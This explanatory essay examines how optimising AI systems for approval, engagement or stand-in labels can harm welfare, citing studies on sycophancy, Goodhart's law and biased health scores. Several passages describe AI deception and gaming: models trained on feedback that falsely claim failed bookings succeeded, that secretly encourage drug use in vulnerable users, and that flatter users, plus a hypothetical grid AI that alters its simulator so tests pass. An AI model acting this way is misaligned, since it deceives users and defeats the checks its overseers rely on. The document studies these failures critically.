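The assistant earns more reward for flattery than for honesty once users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have more than 40% of the weight. OpenAI has said that its reward signals reflect considerations such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, but it did not give the weights in its account of the episode.

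Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new reward relied on much the same kind of evidence, so a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups can be expected to do well in these trials.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not test for it. The company decided to trust the positive results from users over the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong call.

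In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from 29 April, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. The company had focused too much on short-term feedback, according to a post on its community forum that reproduces part of the announcement (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). But people can stay satisfied for years if they never discover that the advice was bad. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The episode is therefore better evidence that approval-based tests can miss sycophancy than that the thumbs signal caused it.

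### Experiments that train on approval

Researchers can isolate the effect of the reward by training models themselves. Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to earn approval from users simulated by other language models. The main model they trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already gone through safety training and behaved well in most of the test situations.

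In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback when told about an error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

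In a setting that resembled therapy, only 2% of simulated users rewarded the assistant for encouraging behaviour such as drug use or violence. The assistant learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and to encourage them, while still advising everyone else properly. An average would hide this almost completely, because 98% of an assistant's answers would be fine even if it gave harmful advice to every user in the vulnerable 2%. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the assistant scored no worse than it had before training.

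Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An assistant's stated concern for its users is therefore poor evidence that its advice will help them.

These experiments are weak evidence of how often commercial assistants behave this way. The models were small even for 2024, and the researchers built the users' weaknesses into the simulation. But the case with 2% of users rests on only a weak assumption about real people, that a few of them don't reward good advice. Training on approval can harm those few even when most users do reward it.

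One remedy is to ask for ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained one version of a shopping assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated result of the purchase. Language models supplied all the training ratings.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the assistants. Each participant saw three products and was given a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, but had to ask the assistant about the products' features. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to return the product.

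The study scored each decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a buyer who paid £500 when a suitable one was available for £400 scored 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
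| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer one over another. On average, people who used the one trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing.

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the assistant can influence that expectation. If none of the televisions has 8K resolution, saying that one does will please the customer until it arrives. Raters who know the outcome don't reward the false claim. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation of the outcome can help, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, because the assistant then gains nothing by misleading the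 customer.

The shopping task suits this method unusually well. The researchers gave participants a requirement and a set of questions with prepared replies, and participants found out at once whether the purchase had been a mistake. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may not know for years whether they chose well, and may never know how things would have gone otherwise. A late rating also relies on memory, which is subject to distortions such as the peak-end effect.

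### Advice that takes the user's side

Personal disputes are a harder case because the assistant hears only one side, and nobody can look up the right answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on requests for advice and found that they endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than human advisers did. It also tested them on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

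A Reddit vote is a rough standard and mostly reflects American norms. Companies have since replaced many of the models, so the percentages describe the models of 2025. The experiments on how people respond to sycophantic advice are less likely to become outdated.

In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined being the person asking for advice. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of conversation. Participants were randomly assigned either a sycophantic assistant or one more willing to disagree, then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

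| Sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic advice | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the advice | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A company choosing between these assistants by ratings, trust or expected retention would have picked the sycophantic one. One possible reason for its effect is that it mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

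In the experiment on people's own conflicts, the style of advice changed what participants thought of themselves and what they planned to do, and the style they rated higher made them less conciliatory. Because the experiment compared two assistants with each other, it doesn't measure how far each one moved people from what they would have thought without advice. It also measured intentions, and some people who say they will apologise never do. Whether the advice left participants worse off depends on the conflict, since in some cases they may have been right to stand firm.

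In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Anthropic, used a language model to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave people with false beliefs or with moral judgements that weren't their own, or lead them to act in ways that didn't fit their values.

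Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In some conversations, the assistant agreed with users who believed a conspiracy was following them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word.

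To learn what users thought of such conversations, the researchers classified a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs of actual harm:

- When users had acted against their values, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then regretting it, approval was well below average.
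- When users had come to believe something false, approval was above average.

Late ratings can detect harm that people come to recognise. They are much less useful for false beliefs, because a man who has become convinced that his colleagues are spying on him will probably be grateful for the help. Most users who had acted on false beliefs still expressed belief rather than regret.

The ratings are limited evidence. Few people press the buttons, those who do may be unusual, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The study also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A conversation with potential for harm may also do none, since someone who asks for help with a difficult message may simply write badly. But users did not rate these conversations lower, which they should have done if they found them unpleasant.

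### Time with a chatbot and loneliness

Companies also treat frequent use as a sign of approval. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

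On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or something else could have caused either change. The trial therefore can't establish whether using a chatbot makes people more or less lonely.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier than others who had started out equally lonely. They also socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so heavy use might have caused the loneliness, or people whose month was going badly might have turned to the chatbot more. Either way, a company that measured success in minutes of use would have counted its lonelier users as its most successful.

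Time spent is hard to interpret on its own, as the comparison of voice and text shows. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. After adjustment for time spent, both voice groups, including the one with the most use, were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. These advantages disappeared among people who used the voices for long periods. The voices themselves led people to talk for longer, so adjusting for time removes some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

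### What developers say they aim for

Developers' stated aims have moved away from immediate approval. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which is a retention metric. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to consider users' long-term well-being, avoid flattery, and encourage only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection.

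Sharma and colleagues report that developers now often generate training examples from written aims of this kind, although human feedback is still central. But OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. Later the same year, Cheng and colleagues, who are independent of the developers, found high rates of endorsement in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

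Anthropic's researchers also tested a preference model that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude write up to 32 answers to each, and let the preference model pick the best. Giving the model more answers to choose from did not much change the share of its picks that were disempowering. Users' thumbs-up ratings seemed to favour such answers, but on these artificial prompts the preference model neither favoured nor discouraged them.

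None of these tests measured whether people's lives went better. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), cited in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), studied this more directly. They found that people readily followed personal advice from an AI system, but their well-being didn't improve as a result.

### Whether to offer an assistant that disagrees more

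Anderson and colleagues propose that every developer offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users could ask the assistant to act as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. Follow-up questions days or weeks later would measure things like regret and progress towards the user's goals. The ordinary assistant would remain available for tasks like coding and summarising, where immediate approval is a reasonable guide.

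However, adults may want comfort or plain compliance, and may be right to want it. A widow who can't sleep may want to hear that her grief is normal. A man who has decided to resign may want a resignation letter without a discussion of his career. Desire theorists would say that both benefit from getting what they want, and hedonists would count the widow's relief. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and complained again when it turned cold.

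The proposal answers much of this objection by leaving the choice to users. The assistant would have to briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it or change modes, which also reduces the worry about paternalism. An assistant can often comfort people without endorsing what they did, for example by telling a man that his anger is understandable but not that he was right to shout.

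The objection is also weak when approval depends on a false belief. The shopper who asked for an 8K television did not want a pleasant falsehood about its resolution, and the tenant did not want to lose her home. Correcting them serves aims they already have. In a quarrel, someone else's interests are at stake too. If an assistant persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, his satisfaction isn't enough to show that the advice was good, because some of the harm falls on her.

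A voluntary mode has a different weakness, because the people who most want agreement may be the least likely to choose a coach. Someone who believes that an assistant has uncovered a conspiracy has no reason to look for a more sceptical one. Anderson and colleagues present no trial of their proposal, so it isn't clear how many people would use such a mode or benefit from it. The screen-time experiment is somewhat encouraging, since most participants who could set limits on their own use did so. But changes to those limits took effect only the next day, whereas a user could switch off the coach as soon as it said something unwelcome. A delay before switching would make the mode more effective, but it would weaken the user's right to overrule the assistant, and that right is what makes the proposal acceptable to people who want to decide for themselves.

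## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Clicks and ratings can mislead even about things they respond to. An objective may also have no term at all for something that matters, such as the sleep a user loses to a feed. The argument from complexity predicts that a strong optimiser, meaning a system that is very good at raising its objective, will damage whatever the objective omits:

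1. Welfare has many components.
2. A workable objective names only some of them.
3. The components compete for shared resources, such as time or money.
4. A strong optimiser moves resources towards the components that its objective names.
5. So the other components decline.

Objective list theorists readily accept that welfare has many components, and desire theorists can accept it because most people want many things. Hedonists recognise only one component, pleasure, but pleasure comes from many sources, such as friends and rest, and the argument works just as well for sources of welfare as for components.

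Objectives include only a few of the things that matter, mainly because the others are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a feed whose designers can easily measure advertising revenue. Measuring engagement quality and content diversity takes them more effort, and they can barely measure community well-being. A life-satisfaction survey covers everything in one number, but that number responds too weakly to everyday changes in a ranking to guide them.

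The claim that components compete is the weakest premise, because it is true of some and false of others. A day has 24 hours, so an extra hour of video has to replace something. But a nurse's visit can both improve a patient's health and relieve her loneliness, and a chat assistant can explain something more clearly without the reader losing anything.

Whether a system can move resources depends on what it controls. A ranking formula can only reorder the posts it has, and a patient's score changes nothing until staff act on it. A company that also controls notifications and autoplay can take up much more of a user's time.

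Even if all four premises hold, it follows only that the omitted components decline. Welfare as a whole could still rise if the named components gained more than the omitted ones lost.

### A model with omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows when the losses outweigh the gains. It describes the world with L attributes, numbers that each measure something a person cares about. The person's true utility, U, rises with every attribute, and so does a function C, which represents resource use. Only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, so once resources run out, nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

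The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The system then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible. If this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute, use the freed resources for an included one and get a higher score. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) derives the same result for a hypothetical AI that runs an economy. The AI provides as little as possible of any good that its objective omits, because producing the good uses resources and adds nothing to the score.

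Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week and spends *a* of them on videos and *b* with friends, so *a* + *b* = 10. Her true utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the one before. A video service's proxy for her utility counts only *a*.

| Hours of video (a) | Hours with friends (b) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
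| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At first the service makes her better off, because an extra hour of video is worth more to her than the hour with friends it replaces. At eight hours she is only as well off as she was at the start. As her time with friends approaches zero, her utility falls without limit.

The harm from the omission depends on the shape of her utility function. If her true utility were a + b, every way of dividing the ten hours would be worth 10, and the omission would do no harm.

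Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under one condition, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. If the condition doesn't hold, the result fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

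How bad things get often depends on the floor. If the woman never skips a weekly two-hour dinner with friends, the service can push her only as far as (8, 2), where she is no worse off than at the start. In the paper's feed example, utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality start at 4 each, and diversity and community well-being at about 5.8 each, for a total of 19.7. The best possible total is 20, with every attribute at 5. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality and the other two have a floor of zero, the total rises briefly and then falls to 14.1, a substantial but limited loss.

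A simpler test uses what the paper calls sensitivity, the extra utility from spending one more unit of resources on an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the attribute's level. In the example it is 1/a for video and 1/b for friends. The general condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, U and C are each sums of separate terms for the attributes, and the cost of raising an attribute never drops below some positive amount.

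The model so far allows waste. A system might raise the woman's video time from 2 hours to 2.1 while cutting her time with friends from 8 hours to 1, perhaps by leaving her too tired to go out. The proxy rises, but her utility drops from 2.77 to 0.74. If designers can't rule out this waste, the only way to guarantee that she won't be worse off is to switch the system off immediately.

Results are better when the optimiser wastes nothing, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise a named one. If the proxy names the attributes with the highest sensitivities, every small enough improvement in the proxy also improves true utility. At (2, 8), the sensitivity of video is 0.5 and that of friends is 0.125, so video is the right attribute to count, and it remains so up to (5, 5). For someone who starts at (8, 2), the same proxy lowers true utility from the first minute.

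### Why early success is weak evidence

A company that tested the service only on people who watched between two and five hours would correctly find that welfare rose whenever the proxy did, but it would not learn what happens after five hours.

The harm also starts slowly. Going from five hours to six lowers the woman's utility by only 0.04 units, which few surveys would detect. Going from eight to nine lowers it by 0.58, and the last 0.9 of an hour in the table lowers it by 2.21. In Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms, activity was up after a month and down after two years. Real metrics can therefore reverse too, though through a different mechanism.

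Early results can also look good because there are still unused resources. If the woman had three hours a week in which she did nothing she enjoyed, the service could fill those before it took any time from her friends. Or the system may not yet be able to increase what its objective names without also providing what the objective leaves out. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers a case in which the omitted goods are safe only until new technology makes it possible to produce the named goods without them. A video service that can hold people's attention only by teaching them something has to keep teaching them until it finds another way to hold their attention.

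### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. A later wording by Keith Hoskin, which Marilyn Strathern popularised, is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. If a post's true value and the error in its score are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a post that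 scores 4 points above average has an expected value only 2 points above average. The highest-scoring post is still the best choice, so this variant does no harm, though the result will tend to be worse than the score suggests.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit predicts damage well on most days but poorly in a hurricane. The example of video and friends also fits, because the relationship reverses at five hours.

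The causal variant arises when someone changes the proxy without changing whatever made it correlate with the goal. Informative answers from a chat assistant tend to be long, so a model that predicts people's ratings may learn to give longer answers higher scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how training the assistant to maximize those scores would produce longer answers that are no better.

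In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. On a feed that rewards replies, people can write posts to start arguments.

The variants of Goodhart's law call for different remedies. A designer who knows how noisy a score is can give it less weight, but that won't stop people from gaming it.

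### When an objective ignores how much people care

An objective can count a person's choices but omit how much each choice is worth to them. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a service that shows each user two items per visit. Popular items have the same average value for everyone, while niche items have high value for a few fans and negative value for other users. Users pick whichever item is best for them at that moment, or neither, so the model does not rely on poor self-control.

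Engagement is the chance that a user picks one of the items. Suppose a popular item is worth 1 on average, doing something else is worth 0, and a niche item is worth 999 to one user in 1,000 and −1 to the rest. With two popular items on the screen, any user picks one on about 84% of visits and gets an average utility of 1.9. Replacing one of them with a niche item has very different effects on the two groups:

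- A fan's engagement rises to almost 100%, and her utility rises to about 999.
- Anyone else's engagement falls to about 76%, and their utility falls to 1.4.

Engagement can't exceed 100%, so it barely reflects the enormous gain to a fan who is shown a niche item. Besbes and colleagues prove that if these fans are rare enough, a service maximises engagement by never showing niche items, and so never identifies the fans.

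Their alternative starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item. It returns to popular items once the user's choices suggest that she isn't a fan, which happens after a single visit for 91% of non-fans. The table compares this policy with showing only popular items, in the limit where fans are extremely rare. The results depend on the discount factor, the weight the service gives the next visit relative to the current one.

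| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A service that looks far ahead therefore gives up about 0.1% of its engagement, and its users' average utility rises by 50%. It can do this without measuring utility, because people's choices between varied items show who the fans are.

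The 53% gain is an average, and all of it goes to the fans. With one fan in 1,000 users, the other 999 are slightly worse off because they see a niche item they don't want once or twice. The size of the gain also depends on the model's assumption that the rarer the fans are, the more they value niche items. Anyone who cares most about the worst-off, or who doubts that one person's pleasure can be worth 999 times another's, would give the gain less weight.

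The conflict with engagement also disappears if fans are slightly more common. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model implies that varied items raise engagement too once fans make up more than about 0.6% of users, so a patient company would show varied items out of self-interest.

Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the service had no information about how people's tastes varied. It showed a mix of items for a fixed number of visits and then whichever type the user had chosen more often. When few people liked niche items and the service planned far ahead, utility again rose with little loss of engagement. But the model has only one niche type, and users never tire of anything or change their tastes. A service with thousands of niches would need a much longer trial period to find the right one for each user.

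### Whether the components move together

One reply to the argument from complexity is that good things tend to go together. For example, healthier people are often happier, and people with close friends are often both healthier and happier. If the components an objective leaves out rise with the ones it includes, leaving them out does no harm.

This reply works only if the components still go together when the system acts, and a correlation in ordinary records doesn't establish that. Suppose three people have three, six and nine free hours a week, and each spends a third of the time on videos and the rest with friends. Across the three, video time and time with friends are perfectly correlated, because each is a fixed share of a person's free time. But if a service persuades each of them to watch for another hour, each loses an hour with friends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)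 draws the same distinction between a correlation and the consequences of a policy. It also warns against assuming that every proxy becomes harmful when a system optimizes it.

In recent theory, whether a proxy stays useful depends partly on how common its extreme errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the proxy as the goal plus an error and study how the goal changes as the system selects higher values of the proxy. An error has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would allow, as they are for wealth but not for height. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal doesn't, the most extreme scores are mostly error. Selecting them may do nothing for the goal, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or may reduce it, which they call the strong form. *Take Goodhart Seriously*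 (2025) summarises the pattern by saying that results get steadily worse as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's.

These results assumed that the error was unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, a higher proxy still means a higher goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among the top scorers. A company that saw this correlation disappear among its highest-scoring posts could wrongly conclude that its metric had stopped working.

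They also study a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Misleading headlines might be an example, if those that attract far more clicks than they deserve are also worth the least to readers. Stronger selection then drives the goal towards zero. For one setting of their formula, raising an already high threshold tenfold cuts the goal's expected value to about a hundredth of what it was. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is the reverse of what the earlier work suggested.

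The argument from correlation is therefore sometimes right, but to tell when, a designer would need to know how the errors behave at the extremes, where data are scarcest. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy-tailed errors are in real applications.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

Designers can also stop before the proxy reaches its maximum. In the example with video and friends, stopping anywhere between two and eight hours leaves the woman better off than at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, some proxy, optimised to some level, does better than acting without information, however little information designers can give about what they want. Marklund et al. limit optimisation by penalising moves away from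 a harmless starting policy, much as developers do when they train chat assistants on ratings.

The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists, but designers still have to find it. If they could measure true utility well enough to know exactly when to stop, they would hardly need the proxy. A cautious designer can stop early but will lose some of the benefit.

Another option is a quantilizer, a system that chooses at random from the best-scoring share of its options. If all divisions of the woman's ten hours are equally likely at first, and the system picks from the tenth of them with the most video time, her average utility would be about 1.25. That is less than the 2.77 she started with, but a system that maximised video time would drive her utility down without limit.

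Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a different limit, in which the system must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Gains in a well-chosen proxy are then real gains, but the designer has to protect many attributes that, by assumption, nobody has specified. The rule may also leave little room for improvement if resources are already fully used. For example, the woman could not watch any more video if her eight hours with friends had to stay fixed.

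### Revising the objective

People rarely leave an objective unchanged. Platforms adjust their weights often, and a company that notices its users sleeping badly can add a term for late-night use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can guarantee steady improvement if the optimiser wastes nothing, the designer always names the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the optimiser changes the world slowly compared with how often people review the objective.

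Suppose the service adds half an hour of video a week with each monthly update, and its designers check the woman's welfare each time. They first see a decline at 5.5 hours, when her utility is only 0.01 below its peak. If each update adds four hours instead, she is watching six hours by the first review, and her utility has risen from 2.77 to 3.18. By the second review, she has no time left for her friends.

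The designers also need to detect the decline, and a loss of 0.01 would be too small to show up in most surveys. They must be free to change the objective even when it is making money, and the harm must be reversible. The woman can call her friends again, but an update next month won't help a tenant who has already lost her home through bad advice.

With very capable systems, fixing problems as they appear may not be enough. Marklund and colleagues imagine software that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the software loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers can fix any such problem once they know about it, but they can't list every possible problem in advance. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, making a fixed objective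 safe for a sufficiently capable system would take an impractical amount of information. The proof doesn't cover objectives that keep changing, and the paper suggests that having the system continue to learn people's preferences while it runs is one possible way to reduce the risk without making it less capable.

The main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is unrealistic. An extension lets designers generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. The paper also acknowledges that most known cases of systems exploiting flaws in their objectives have been benign, and that designers could typically fix them. Revising the objective is a fairly good answer to the argument from complexity for a feed, whose effects are mostly gradual, but a much weaker one for a system that can do great damage before anyone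 checks it.

A revised objective that includes every attribute people value can still weigh those attributes wrongly. Neth (2026) pointed out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered only proxies that leave attributes out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, therefore study proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off wrongly. They show that for any state in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another, optimising some proxy of this kind leads to that state. For example, restaurant software that valued both meals served and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely. The result does not show that designers are likely to choose such a proxy.

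In the example with video and friends, the form of the proxy matters more than the exact weights. If the proxy is 2 ln a + ln b, which gives video twice its proper weight, the woman ends up with 6.7 hours of video and a utility of 3.10, close to the best possible 3.22. If the proxy is a + 0.9b, the weights are nearly equal, but the service maximizes it by filling all ten hours with video. A weighted sum has no diminishing returns, so the activity with a slightly larger weight can take up all the time. Feeds also combine their predictions in a weighted sum.

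Adding a term to an objective can make it worse if the term rewards a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small reward for the means can stop a system from pursuing the end. Suppose a language app gets 100 points when a learner passes an exam, and its designers add 5 points for each day of practice because practice helps people pass. Learners who pass usually stay away for months, so the app averages only about 1 point a day from exams, while a learner who keeps practising earns it 5 points a day. The app would score highest if its learners practised every day and never took the exam.

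## Stand-in labels in health, lending and court decisions

A defendant can't opt out of a court's risk score the way someone can close an app when they dislike its feed, and a patient may never learn that the hospital uses one. Because the people affected don't choose whether to come back and rarely get to rate the result, developers can't rely on retention and ratings to detect problems. Developers mostly check how accurately a system predicts its label, such as next year's medical costs or a new arrest, which doesn't test whether they chose the right label.

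### Testing a label against its concept

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many harms from automated decision systems arise because developers treat a label as if it were the concept behind it. They propose that developers test labels as social scientists test questionnaires, starting with reliability, which is whether a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. The software for Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, used an unreliable measure of monthly wages. It added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a one-month window. If a claimant received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same window. The software would then calculate her monthly wage as £2,000 and reduce her benefit, although a window that began a few days later would have given the correct figure of £1,000.

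A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing, which is a failure of construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat each as a matter of degree.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | People with high medical costs are mostly ill |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Medical costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
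| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same concept? | A teacher got a low score from software but excellent reviews from her principal and colleagues |
| Discriminant | Does it vary with things it shouldn't? | Cost-based scores differ by race in ways that illness doesn't explain |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that developers didn't use to build it? | Black and white patients with equal cost scores differ in health |
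| Hypothesis | Does it support interesting hypotheses about the concept? | Poorer people tend to be less healthy, but students from wealthy families have low incomes and good health |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Schools that judged teachers by pupils' test scores encouraged them to teach to the test |

Agreement between two measures is weak evidence that either is accurate if both have the same fault. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Suppose that 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police catch half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates would be 10% and 5%, so a perfect predictor of arrests would rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. Another score trained on arrests would agree with it, and both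 would pass any test that used arrests to measure reoffending.

### Cost as a label for illness

The patient score is the best-documented case of a label that differs from its concept. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial product that produces such scores in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its extra-care programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

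As a predictor of cost, the score was close to unbiased. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on what a doctor chose to write down, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

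The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less to treat than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, the demands of work, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could run this procedure, because it relies on health records from the year that the score has to predict.

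In a more practical test, the researchers changed the label. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
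| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

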